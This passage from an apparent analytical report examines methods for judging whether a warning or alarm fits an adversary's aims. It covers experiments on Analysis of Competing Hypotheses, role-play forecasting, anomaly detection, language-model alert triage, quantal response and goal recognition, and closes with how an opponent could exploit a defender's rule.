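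| Evidence | Invasion | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles near the border | 2 | 0 |
| New field hospital | 2 | 0 |
| Cancelled leave | 2 | 1 |
| Bridging equipment near the river | 2 | 0 |
| No call-up of reserves | −2 | −1 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** |

Positive ratings don't affect the totals, so the exercise hypothesis ranks first even though four of the five pieces of evidence strongly suggest an invasion and almost nothing suggests an exercise.

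Bayes' rule can give the opposite answer. Suppose the ratings from 2 down to −2 mean that the evidence would appear 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time if the hypothesis were true. If the five pieces are independent under each hypothesis, the probability of seeing all of them is:

- in an invasion, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.066
- in an exercise, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.026

The evidence therefore favours an invasion by about 2.5 to 1.

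Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misreading the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But analysts mostly ask about particular events, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon, and one conflicting fact rarely settles such a question. In the example, the neighbour might be invading without its reserves.

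The totals also depend on how readily an analyst gives a −2, so analysts who agree about the evidence can rank the hypotheses differently. Suppose three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A, for a total of −5, and that three pieces count more strongly against hypothesis B. The first analyst rates all three −2, for a total of −6, and ranks A first. The second gives two ratings of −2 and one of −1, for a total of −5, which makes a tie. The third rates all three −1, for a total of −3, and ranks B first.

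The ACH matrix also does not account for base rates, which is a bigger problem for a plausibility check. If the neighbour holds 99 exercises for every invasion, evidence that favours invasion by 2.5 to 1 leaves the odds of invasion at about 1 to 40. If exercises and invasions were equally likely to begin with, the same evidence would make the odds 2.5 to 1 in favour of invasion. The matrix is identical in both cases. An analyst could add a row for the rarity of invasions, but the lowest possible rating is −2, so that row could count no more heavily than the missing reserves.

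### An experiment with fifty analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had on average 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to take their scheduled ACH training and then use the method on a problem. The other half could approach the problem however they liked and received the training afterwards.

The analysts had to work out a detainee's tribe, one of four in a fictional region called Zuma. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had twelve clues, such as the detainee's age, languages and clothing. For each clue, they also knew what percentage of each tribe it applied to. The instructions mentioned a truth serum so that nobody would worry about the detainee lying.

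The researchers calculated the correct answers with Bayes' rule, treating the clues as independent within each tribe. The same figures show what would happen to an analyst who interpreted the clues perfectly but ignored the base rates:

| Tribe | Base rate | Probability from clues alone | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
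| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

That analyst would choose the Acanda, even though they are the least likely. An overseer makes the same mistake by noticing how well the evidence fits an invasion but forgetting how rare invasions are.

The ACH group did no better than the control group at estimating the probabilities:

| Measure | Perfect score | Control group | ACH group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 0 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
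| Sum of the four probabilities | 100% | 154% | 177% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking | 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of clues | 1 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. The ACH group's larger error could be due to chance (p = 0.14), so the experiment provides no good evidence that ACH helps and only weak evidence that it harms.

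The ACH group was much better at judging which clues were useful, perhaps because they had to compare each clue with every hypothesis. But this did not make their probabilities more accurate. Analysts in the control group who judged clues better also tended to estimate probabilities better, but this relationship was almost absent in the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH directs attention to one piece of evidence at a time and leaves analysts with a poor rule for combining the pieces. They did not expect this result and want others to try to reproduce it.

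Both groups gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. Psychologists call this an *unpacking effect*, in which people assign more total probability to possibilities when they consider them separately than when they consider them together. When the same analysts judged only whether the detainee came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two answers added up to roughly 100%. An overseer who considers invasion, bluff, exercise and blockade one after another could easily overestimate the probability of each.

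### Other experiments on ACH

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same fifty analysts and found that the ACH group had not followed all the steps. The evidence on whether the method reduced bias was mixed. Most of the ACH group had counted supporting evidence as well as contradictions, and 80% of the control group had drawn up a matrix without being told to. The two groups' methods were therefore more alike than their instructions, which may have hidden some of the method's effect, good or bad. But Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report that the ACH group was less likely to use the base rates, a difference that bears on the plausibility check.

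Supporters of ACH could object that real evidence does not come with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel ran an experiment with vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether the suspect in each of six graffiti cases was a gang member or a street artist. A background check might show that the suspect was "likely" one or the other, and informants' claims came with the letter and number codes that intelligence services use to grade a source's reliability and a claim's credibility. Before seeing the cases, participants stated what probability each term and code meant to them. Some then used ACH software, while the rest used no set method.

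The cases had no correct answers, so Karvetski and Mandel measured coherence instead of accuracy. They checked whether a participant's two probabilities added up to 100%, whether the participant judged cases with the same structure alike, and whether the answers followed from the participant's own numbers under Bayes' rule. ACH gave no advantage on any of several such tests. Both groups changed their minds too little in response to evidence. ACH users also tended to rate evidence that favoured neither explanation as if it favoured one of them.

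Another experiment they cite found that ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence, and did so even more when the overlap was more obvious. An overseer using ACH on an AI system's report could make the same mistake by listing the AI's conclusion and the satellite images it was based on in separate rows.

ACH is mainly meant to reduce *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for or rely on evidence that supports a favoured hypothesis. It isn't clear how badly analysts suffer from this bias. In one study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets with no ACH training worked through four problems, each with two hypotheses and twelve pieces of evidence already rated as consistent or inconsistent. The problems were designed so that a person's choice of hypothesis would reveal how they had weighed the evidence. About 66% balanced supporting and contradicting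 evidence, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contradicting evidence, as ACH prescribes.

Two of the problems differed only in how credible the evidence was, so a careful analyst would answer them differently. Nearly everyone who had balanced the evidence gave different answers, but only a third of those who had relied on contradictions did. The second group had only nine people, so the exact share means little.

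The standard ACH layout, which puts the hypotheses in columns, may not help either. In a related experiment, 161 staff and students at a British university saw similar problems presented as an ACH-style matrix, a matrix with the hypotheses in rows, or paragraphs of text. People who saw the hypotheses in rows were the least likely to show confirmation bias by relying only on supporting evidence.

### Correcting and averaging the probabilities

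Mandel and colleagues improved the fifty analysts' answers without changing how the analysts reasoned. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to the closest set that adds up to 100%. For example, an analyst who gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%, would get 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This adjustment reduced the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. They then averaged the adjusted probabilities of all fifty analysts, which reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts.

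Some of this improvement is only weak evidence of the analysts' skill. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by about as much, because the average of many random guesses is close to 25% for each tribe. Someone who answered 25% for every tribe would have had an error of about 0.13, well below that of the typical analyst. But the analysts did have some real knowledge, since averaging their answers steadily improved the ranking of the four tribes, while averaging random numbers did not.

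The base rates alone would have been almost as accurate as all fifty analysts together. An analyst who ignored every clue and answered with the base rates of 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% would have had an error of about 0.10. Most of the analysts would have been more accurate if they had done this, since they had been given the base rates. This is only one problem, though, and the clues might matter far more in another.

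An overseer could use both corrections in a plausibility check. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an invasion at 40%, a bluff at 50%, an exercise at 50% and something else at 20%. These add up to 160%, so the overseer would divide each by 1.6. That lowers the chance of invasion to 25%, which could change what the government does. The overseer could then average the results from two or three analysts who had worked separately.

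Averaging judgments cancels out errors that differ from person to person, so it would not have helped Israel's analysts in 1973, who shared a mistaken theory about Egypt. Making probabilities add up to 100% also cannot add an explanation that nobody has listed.

Training analysts in Bayes' rule may also help. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which analysts gave probabilities for two hypotheses and then chose between them. Only 53% chose, in all eight problems, the hypothesis they had rated more probable. After brief training with diagrams that divide a population into whole numbers of cases, 83% did. For example, a diagram might show that a warning system raises 9 alarms before real attacks and 50 in quiet weeks. These counts already include the base rate, so an analyst can see that 9 of the 59 alarms, about 15%, are real.

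### What defenders say the methods are for

Supporters of structured techniques claim benefits beyond accuracy. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter in which the CIA's Richards Heuer set out the method of that name, recommends it for controversial questions where analysts want an "audit trail" of what they considered and how they reached their judgment. According to *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (Sheen, 2021), a summary of the textbook Heuer later wrote with Randolph Pherson, the techniques are part of a move from analysts working alone to working in groups, where written reasoning lets colleagues review each other's work and find disagreements early.

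Transparency would be valuable in a plausibility check. If an overseer dismisses an alarm because the attack makes no sense, a colleague can challenge that reasoning only if the overseer has explained it. But an audit trail is useful only if it records how the analyst actually reasoned. In the experiment with British analysts, most of the ACH group departed from the scoring rule, so a reviewer who looked only at the totals could have misunderstood how they reached their conclusions.

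Defenders also argue that the methods make analysts consider more hypotheses. The experiments barely test this claim, because the researchers supplied the hypotheses. In Zuma, the detainee had to belong to one of four tribes. The analysts who misjudged Iraq, however, never seriously considered that Saddam had disarmed. If ACH had made them write that possibility down, the benefit might have outweighed any harm a scoring rule could do.

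Mandel and colleagues reply that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to work on a messier one. That is a good argument against adding up contradictions, but not against listing more hypotheses, since the right one is easier to overlook in a messier problem. An overseer could keep the list of explanations and the written record, and replace the totals with probabilities that start from a base rate. Filling in a matrix takes time, and analysts who trust its totals may pay less attention to base rates, although Mandel and colleagues report that many trainers think analysts have "nothing to lose" by using these techniques.

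### Can people predict an opponent by taking its role?

No controlled test of Red Team Analysis itself appears to have been published. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people predicted decisions in real conflicts. In *Role Thinking* (2011), the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 organisational behaviour students to consider how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, and then to predict what the parties would decide. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the others 33%, compared with 28% for guessing.

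Green and Armstrong got much better results when groups of students acted out the conflict with each other in the parties' roles. The groups' decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. If all the options in a conflict were equally likely beforehand, a 60% success rate would multiply the odds of the predicted decision by about four, while just thinking about the roles would multiply them by less than 1.3.

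Expertise did little to improve forecasts of decisions in conflicts. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found that neither group did much better than guessing. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) tested specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of how rational parties respond to each other. Their expertise seems the most relevant to a plausibility check. Before the results came out, 77 academics, students and practitioners had expected game theorists to be right about 50% of the time and students acting out the conflicts about 40%.

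| Method | Correct across eight conflicts | Correct for Iraq and Syria, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% | 33% |
| Students using their own judgment | 31% | 51% |
| Game theorists | 31% | 75% |
| Students acting out the conflict | 62% | 90% |

Game theorists with more than five years' experience did no better than the others, and neither did those who spent longer on the task. Students who acted out the conflicts were more accurate than the game theorists in all eight. One likely reason is that a person thinking alone has to imagine several rounds of threats and replies, whereas a group can watch them happen. Green could also combine the simulations into a single forecast by taking their most common outcome, which matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts.

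Imagining another person's view can even make predictions worse. *A matter of perspective*, an article from the accountancy body ACCA, describes 25 experiments in which the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues asked 2,816 Americans and Israelis to predict other people's thoughts, feelings and preferences. Taking the other person's perspective never improved accuracy and seemed to reduce it. If someone has a mistaken idea of the other side, reasoning carefully from it may make them more mistaken.

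These experiments are only a rough guide to military warning. Most of Green's eight conflicts were about pay, business or public funding, and participants chose from a short list of possible decisions, one of which was always correct. An overseer has to judge a single reported action, and the true explanation may be one that nobody has considered. A red team of specialists with secret intelligence would also know far more than students reading a short description, but the specialists might share a mistaken view that the students had never learned.

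The only conflict between states was the 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria. Syria had dammed the Euphrates, both countries were massing troops at the border, and Saudi Arabia was trying to mediate. Participants had to predict whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. The game theorists did well here. They got six of eight forecasts right, while the simulations got nine of ten right. With so few forecasts, that gap could easily be chance. The crisis also ended without a war, so anyone who assumed that rational governments would avoid one would have been right too.

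## Can the comparison with an adversary model be computed?

Security software already compares computer activity with a model automatically, millions of times a day, but the model usually describes normal behaviour rather than an opponent's aims. Economists and computer scientists have formulas for predicting what an opponent with given aims would do, and for inferring its aims from its actions. An overseer could run either calculation on a laptop, but good numbers to put into it are hard to find.

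### Scoring what is unusual

Anomaly detection looks for observations that depart from the usual pattern. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) sorts them into three types:

- A *point anomaly* is a single observation that is abnormal by itself. For example, an account that opens about fifty files a day might suddenly open 40,000.
- A *contextual anomaly*, as noted earlier, is abnormal only in its circumstances. A log-in from the accounts department is routine on a weekday morning but anomalous at three on a Sunday morning.
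- A *collective anomaly* is a group of observations that is abnormal as a whole, even if each one is normal. In some denial-of-service attacks, thousands of ordinary-looking requests arrive together and overwhelm a website.

Some methods that find point anomalies miss the other types altogether, according to *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020).

The simplest detectors score an observation by how many standard deviations it is from the average. If an account opens 50 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, a day with 90 files gets a score of 4. The analyst then chooses a threshold for raising an alarm.

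Larger systems combine many weak signals. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested several on a simulated network modelled on Google's published designs. One detector learns the usual activity of each person, device and service, and flags unusual volumes and pairings it has never seen, such as an engineer using an unfamiliar server. Another flags events that rarely follow the two before them. Each signal then adds to a running risk score for the person or device:

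new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight of the signal)

Two signals with weights of 0.4 and 0.5 give a risk of 0.7, which is enough for an alert. In the version Canale recommends, a rule that fires ninety times a day gets a tenth of the weight it would have if it almost never fired.

A strategic plausibility check, unlike an anomaly detector, tests whether an event fits an opponent's purpose. An anomaly score measures how improbable the evidence would be on a normal day, while an adversary model estimates how probable it would be in an attack. The likelihood ratio compares these two probabilities. An event can be improbable in both cases. If the neighbour's army scrapped its bridging equipment, an anomaly detector might score that very high, even though it would make an invasion less likely.

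A real attack may be rare and still make strategic sense. Egypt's crossing of the Suez Canal in 1973 was a sharp break from the years before it, but it fitted Sadat's aims. A detector trained on Egypt's repeated exercises might have given the build-up before the crossing a low score.

A high score also does not identify the cause. *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2025) gives the example of a sudden drop in a website's traffic, which could come from a denial-of-service attack or a broken server.

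### How many security alarms are false?

Intrusions are rare compared with harmless activity, so even a very good detector can raise many false alarms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small computer network that produces a million activity records a day. Two intrusions a day affect about ten records each, so about 20 of the million records are hostile. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, or about 10 a day, then about a third of its alarms are false.

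Missing some intrusions barely changes the share of alarms that are real. If the detector caught only 70% of the hostile records, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But if it wrongly flagged 1 harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every intrusion. Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such a system. These figures are assumptions, not measurements.

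Published false-alarm rates vary widely. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of AI agents for sorting security alerts, cites rates of nearly 99% in research and 40–45% in industry reports. Some of the gap may come from differing definitions. A rule can correctly detect a suspicious pattern that turns out to have a legitimate cause, and some people may not count that as a false alarm.

Language models can remove many false alarms, but they also dismiss real attacks. In Canale's simulation, rules that matched known signs of attack caught 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Combining weak signals caught 49% of them with no more than ten false alarms a day. When Canale had a language model review alerts, it removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but also 31–44% of the attacks.

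These figures give rough likelihood ratios for the model's verdicts. When the model keeps an alert, the odds that the alert is real rise about sixfold. A dismissal only reduces the odds to between a third and a half of what they were, so it is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Canale got better results by limiting what the model could dismiss. Fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and Google's Gemini 4 reviewed the rest. This system caught 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and Gemini dismissed none of the 25 attacks left for it to decide. On three new simulated networks, the system caught 57% of attacks, and Gemini dismissed four. The system caught only 17% of attacks of types Canale had not used to tune it. The simulation records every layer of the network and links each action to an identity, so attacks on real networks are likely to be harder to catch.

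In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) used a four-day recording of network activity instead. They gave a language model 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to an attack, and let it search the surrounding logs before dismissing each alert or passing it to a human. They tried five common ways of organising the model's reasoning, and with each one the model dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

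The model often treated an empty search as a reason to dismiss the alert. With four of the five methods, it dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing. But finding nothing is evidence against an attack only if the search would probably have found one, as with the satellites that reported nothing in 1979.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which separate AI agents propose a decision, challenge it and judge the dispute. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It passed about 230 alerts to analysts, 18.4% of the total, and roughly 12 of those were false.

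This is a large improvement, but the sample was unusually easy to sort. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so anyone who knew this could have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Attacks also made up 18% of the alerts. If they made up one in a thousand and the system's error rates stayed the same, only about 8% of the alerts it passed on would be attacks.

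Many tests contain too few attacks to measure how often a model misses them. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 dismissed all 30 false alarms in one dataset but also dismissed one of the five real attacks. With so few attacks, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%.

### Predicting an opponent that makes mistakes

*Quantal response* is a model of an opponent that usually chooses good options but sometimes chooses worse ones. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, use the standard formula, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(λ × its utility):

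P(option) = exp(λ × utility of the option) / sum of exp(λ × utility) for every option

An option's *utility* is how well it serves the opponent's aims. The parameter λ (lambda) measures how reliably the opponent chooses the best option. If λ is 0, the opponent is equally likely to choose any option. As λ grows, the opponent becomes almost certain to choose the best one.

Suppose an opponent is going to launch a nuclear strike. A massive strike is worth −10 to it, and a small one is worth −14 because it would leave the defender able to retaliate in full. At λ = 1, a massive strike is exp(4), or about 55, times as likely as a small one, so about 1.8% of strikes are small. At λ = 0.25, a massive strike is only exp(1), or about 2.7, times as likely, and about 27% of strikes are small.

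The overseer in the earlier missile-warning example needed exactly this figure. An alarm there had odds of 1 to 202 of being real before anyone looked at its content, and half of false alarms showed five missiles. If five missiles is what a small strike would look like, λ has a large effect on the answer:

| λ | Small strikes as a share of all strikes | Odds that a five-missile alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
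| 0 | 50% | 1 to 202 |
| 0.25 | 27% | about 1 to 380 |
| 1 | 1.8% | about 1 to 5,600 |

In that example, it was worth moving leaders to shelters if the odds of an attack were better than 1 to 1,000. An overseer who uses a λ of 0.25 would therefore move them, and one who uses a λ of 1 would not, even if they agree about everything else.

The formula works much less well for estimating whether the opponent will strike at all. If not striking is worth 0, the probability of a strike is about 1 in 22,000 at λ = 1 but 10% at λ = 0.25, and nothing about real governments supports such a jump. It is safer to take the base rate from history and use quantal response only to compare kinds of strike.

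The result also depends on how the overseer divides up the options. If the overseer lists three versions of the small strike, each worth −14, small strikes rise from 27% to 52% of the total at λ = 0.25. The opponent hasn't changed, but the formula gives each version its own share.

A low λ can describe an opponent who is not careless. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists use the same formula for people who always choose what is best for them, but whose choices look random because an observer can see only some of their reasons. By this reasoning, the American analysts of 1962 had grounds to use a low λ for Khrushchev even if they thought he was perfectly sensible, because they did not know what he had heard about American opinion.

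### Working back from actions to aims

*Goal recognition* starts with an opponent's actions and infers its aim. The idea is that observed actions support a goal when they lie on a cheap route to it. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, use planning software to find the cheapest plan for each goal that includes the observed actions, and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between the two costs gives the probability of the actions:

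Δ = cost of the cheapest plan with the actions − cost of the cheapest plan without them

P(actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

Here β has the same role as λ, since a higher β means the opponent is more likely to choose the more efficient plan. Bayes' rule then combines this probability with how likely each goal was beforehand.

In one of their examples, someone moves around a grid one square at a time, and the first move is up. Suppose one possible goal is three squares straight up. Reaching it takes three moves in total if the first is up and five if the first is sideways, so Δ is −2. Another possible goal is three squares up and two to the left, which takes five moves either way, so Δ is 0. With β = 1, the upward move has a probability of 88% if the person has the first goal and 50% if they have the second. If the two goals were equally likely at the start, the first has a probability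 of 64% after the move.

The same method applies to the fresh blood at the neighbour's field hospital. Suppose the neighbour's losses from an invasion would be 100 units with the blood and 104 without it, counting the extra deaths, while its losses from a bluff would be 21 with the blood and 20 without. With β = 1, the neighbour would send blood in 98% of invasions and 27% of bluffs, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. If those are the only two explanations and an invasion had a 5% chance beforehand, seeing the blood raises that chance to 16%.

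In this example the invasion costs about five times as much as the bluff, but this doesn't affect the likelihood ratio, which depends only on how the blood changes the cost of each plan. The 5% prior has to account for whether the neighbour would think a war worth its cost at all. The sceptics of 2022 doubted that Putin would want to invade, and goal recognition could not have settled that.

Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on simulated hackers trying to break into servers, vandalise them, steal information or do some combination of these. Each problem had about 15 possible goals. After seeing a tenth of a hacker's actions, the program always ranked the true goal first or tied for first, with an average of 1.8 goals sharing first place. After half the actions, it ranked the true goal alone in first place in all 15 problems.

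However, the hackers had no reason to hide their aims, and the true goal was always on the list. The method also assumes that the observer and the hacker both know the full starting situation and that every action has a predictable effect. These conditions seldom hold for an overseer observing a government that is preparing for war.

Language models can attempt the same task without planning software. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, compared several with a method based on *landmarks*, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. It scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that have already appeared. This is close to what warning analysts do with indicator lists. The problems included stacking blocks, delivering packages and moving containers at a dock:

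| Share of actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

The figures are the share of problems in which the true goal was among those tied for first. This measure favors the language models when evidence is scarce, because GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.4 named nearly five goals on average after seeing a tenth of the actions, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. GPT-4o was no more accurate after seeing every action than after seeing a tenth of them, which suggests that it relied on what it already expected. An overseer can check for this weakness by showing a model more of the evidence and seeing whether its answer improves.

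### Tests against people

Researchers have tested quantal response in *security games*, in which a defender guards some targets and an attacker picks one to attack. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013), Nguyen, Yang and colleagues had 547 people play 11,102 games. In the main version, inspired by Los Angeles airport, players chose which of eight targets to attack while three guards protected them. Players knew each target's reward and penalty and the probability that it would be guarded.

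The basic formula, with utility equal to the average payoff, fitted what players did in only 8 of 100 versions of the game. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the average payoff with a weighted sum of the probability of a guard, the reward and the penalty, the formula fitted 51. The weights imply that players would give up about 2.7 points of reward to make a guard ten percentage points less likely. The basic formula had allowed for players' mistakes but had assumed the wrong utilities.

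Experts, who were current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, were only slightly closer to perfect rationality than people recruited online. The estimates of λ were 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the online recruits. If a player chooses between two targets and one is worth a point more on average, these estimates imply that an expert picks the better target 71% of the time and an online recruit 68%.

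The improved model was still useful to a defender. Against the intelligence experts, defences based on it did better than defences that assumed a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 versions tested, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. They had a smaller advantage over a cautious method that limits the damage from an attacker's mistakes without predicting them, doing significantly better in six versions and significantly worse in three.

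Other experiments cast doubt on applying one formula to everyone. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) used simple laboratory games and rejected the theory for the players as a group, although for more than half of the individual players it could not reject the theory. In *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games* (2023), 94 people played a poacher choosing where to hunt over 100 rounds. They were more likely to return to a site if the ranger had not caught them there, a habit that a formula based only on current payoffs would miss.

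A good fit can also be weak evidence for a model. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proved that quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game of a standard type if the distribution of players' errors is left unspecified. Like an adversary model, the theory therefore needs extra assumptions before evidence can count against it.

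A rough estimate of λ may still be better than assuming perfect rationality. Rahman and colleagues simulated attacks on computer networks that contained decoys, and deliberately gave the defender wrong beliefs about the attacker. In all 144 scenarios, defences that allowed for the attacker's mistakes did better than defences that assumed a perfect attacker, by 46% to 175%. Most of the benefit came from targets that were equally attractive to the attacker. The usual perfect-rationality model assumes that the attacker will pick whichever of these targets suits the defender best. But the attackers were computer programs, and none of the scenarios involved a government deciding whether to start a war.

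### An opponent who acts only once

Even with thousands of choices from the security games, Nguyen and colleagues did not have enough data to model each player separately, so they fitted their improved model to groups. When they increased the number of targets from eight to 24, they had to estimate the weights again to get the best results. A government that has launched one surprise attack, or none, provides far less data.

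Maximum likelihood, the usual method for estimating λ, gives unreasonable results from a single observation because it picks the value that makes the observed choice most probable. If the opponent in the missile example launched a massive strike, the estimate would be infinite, meaning that the opponent never makes mistakes. If it launched a small strike, the estimate would be 0, meaning that it chooses at random.

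Even unlimited data could not separate λ from the size of the utilities. Strikes worth −10 and −14 with a λ of 1 produce the same behaviour as strikes worth −20 and −28 with a λ of 0.5. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) describes the same problem in studies of how people choose travel routes. An analyst has to assume one of the two before estimating the other.

Several sets of aims can also explain the same behaviour, as with Hamas's restraint before October 2023. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines this problem for methods that infer what someone wants from what they do. It also shows that these methods can give wrong answers if they assume a mistaken theory of how wants lead to actions.

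*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that when an opponent with *n* options responds to one fixed policy, its choices can reveal at most *n* − 1 unknown features of what it wants. Suppose the neighbour can invade, stage an exercise, blockade a port or wait. Even an analyst who knew the exact probability of each could work out how much weight the neighbour gives to at most three concerns, and it may have five: territory, casualties, sanctions, the election and its reputation. To learn more, the analyst would have to see how the neighbour responds when circumstances change. The neighbour might also act out of character to mislead the analyst, as a poacher does in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019).

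An overseer can still try a range of values of λ and see which decisions depend on them. In the missile example, launching in return required roughly even odds of a real attack. For any λ of 0 or more, the odds that a five-missile alarm is real are at most 1 to 202. Even if the opponent always preferred small strikes, the odds would be only 1 to 101, so no adjustment to this part of the model could justify a launch.

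The case for moving leaders to shelters depends on λ and fails when λ is above about 0.55. An overseer who thought values of 0.25 and 1 equally likely could average the two predictions, so that small strikes would be about 14% of strikes. The odds would then be about 1 to 700, enough to justify moving the leaders.

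## Can an adversary exploit the check?

An opponent that knows how overseers judge alarms can plan its attacks accordingly. If it learns that they dismiss small attacks, it has a reason to launch one. It can also feed them a false story that fits their model of the adversary.

### How the rule changes the attacks

In the invented missile-warning example, the odds that an alarm was real were 1 to 202, and they fell to about 1 to 10,000 when the display showed five missiles. That drop depended on the belief that only 1% of real attacks would look so small.

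Suppose the defender has a rule of ignoring five-missile alarms, and the opponent finds out. A small attack would now catch the defender unprepared, so the opponent rewrites its war plans until 60% of the attacks it might launch begin with five missiles. Half of false alarms still show five missiles, because the opponent's plans don't affect the faults in the defender's equipment.

| | Before the rule | After the opponent adapts |
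|---|---|---|
| Share of real attacks that show five missiles | 1% | 60% |
| Share of false alarms that show five missiles | 50% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1/50 | 1.2 |
| Odds that a five-missile alarm is real | about 1 to 10,000 | about 1 to 168 |

Seeing five missiles now slightly raises the odds of an attack instead of lowering them. An overseer who kept using the old ratio would underestimate the odds by a factor of 60 and wrongly leave leaders where they were, because 1 to 168 is well above the 1-to-1,000 threshold for moving them to shelters. Those odds are still far below the threshold for launching missiles in return.

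The overseer could not discover the change from past attacks, because attacks come once a century in the example and the 60% describes plans that the opponent keeps secret. The overseer has to work out how the opponent would respond to the rule, and then recalculate. An opponent that sometimes chooses badly, as in the quantal response model, might shift only partway.

### Would an unpredictable rule be better?

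Game theory can help the defender choose a rule. Suppose the opponent has decided to attack and is choosing between a massive attack and a small one. The defender always takes precautions against a massive attack, which is worth 0 to the opponent. A small attack is worth 4 if the defender ignores the alarm, because it destroys a command centre. It is worth −6 if the defender takes precautions, because the opponent has then started a war and gained little. If the defender takes precautions against a share *r* of small alarms, the value of a small attack is:

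4 × (1 − *r*) − 6 × *r* = 4 − 10*r*

A small attack is therefore the better choice for the attacker whenever *r* is below 40%. With the figures above, the defender is justified in taking precautions after a small alarm if more than about 10% of real attacks would be small.

Neither simple policy is stable. If the defender always ignores small alarms, the opponent will plan small attacks, and the defender should start taking precautions. If the defender always takes precautions, the opponent will plan massive attacks, and the defender will be tempted to ignore small alarms. The game reaches equilibrium only when the defender takes precautions against 40% of small alarms, chosen at random, and about 10% of the opponent's planned attacks are small. Neither side can then gain by changing its policy alone.

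A defender that can bind itself to a policy could do better by announcing that it will respond to half of small alarms at random. The opponent would then have no reason to plan a small attack. The example has about one small false alarm a year, so this policy would cause about one needless alert every two years. A secret policy would not deter an opponent that assumed the defender always ignored small alarms.

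Responding to every small alarm would mean only one alert a year, and that is simpler than responding at random if the precautions are cheap. Randomness is more useful when an alert is expensive or wears out the crews, but it should play no part in a decision to launch nuclear weapons.

An unpredictable rule makes it harder to hold people accountable. If an officer ignored a real attack, investigators would need a record of the random draw to tell whether the officer had followed the rule or been careless. An unpublished rule is worse, because outsiders can't point out its flaws. The Senate report on the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could explain publicly how officers sorted alarms and what had gone wrong. A secret rule can also leak, and the defender may keep trusting it after the opponent has planned around it. One compromise is to publish the probability of a response, keep each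 draw secret until afterwards, and let a committee with security clearance inspect the records.

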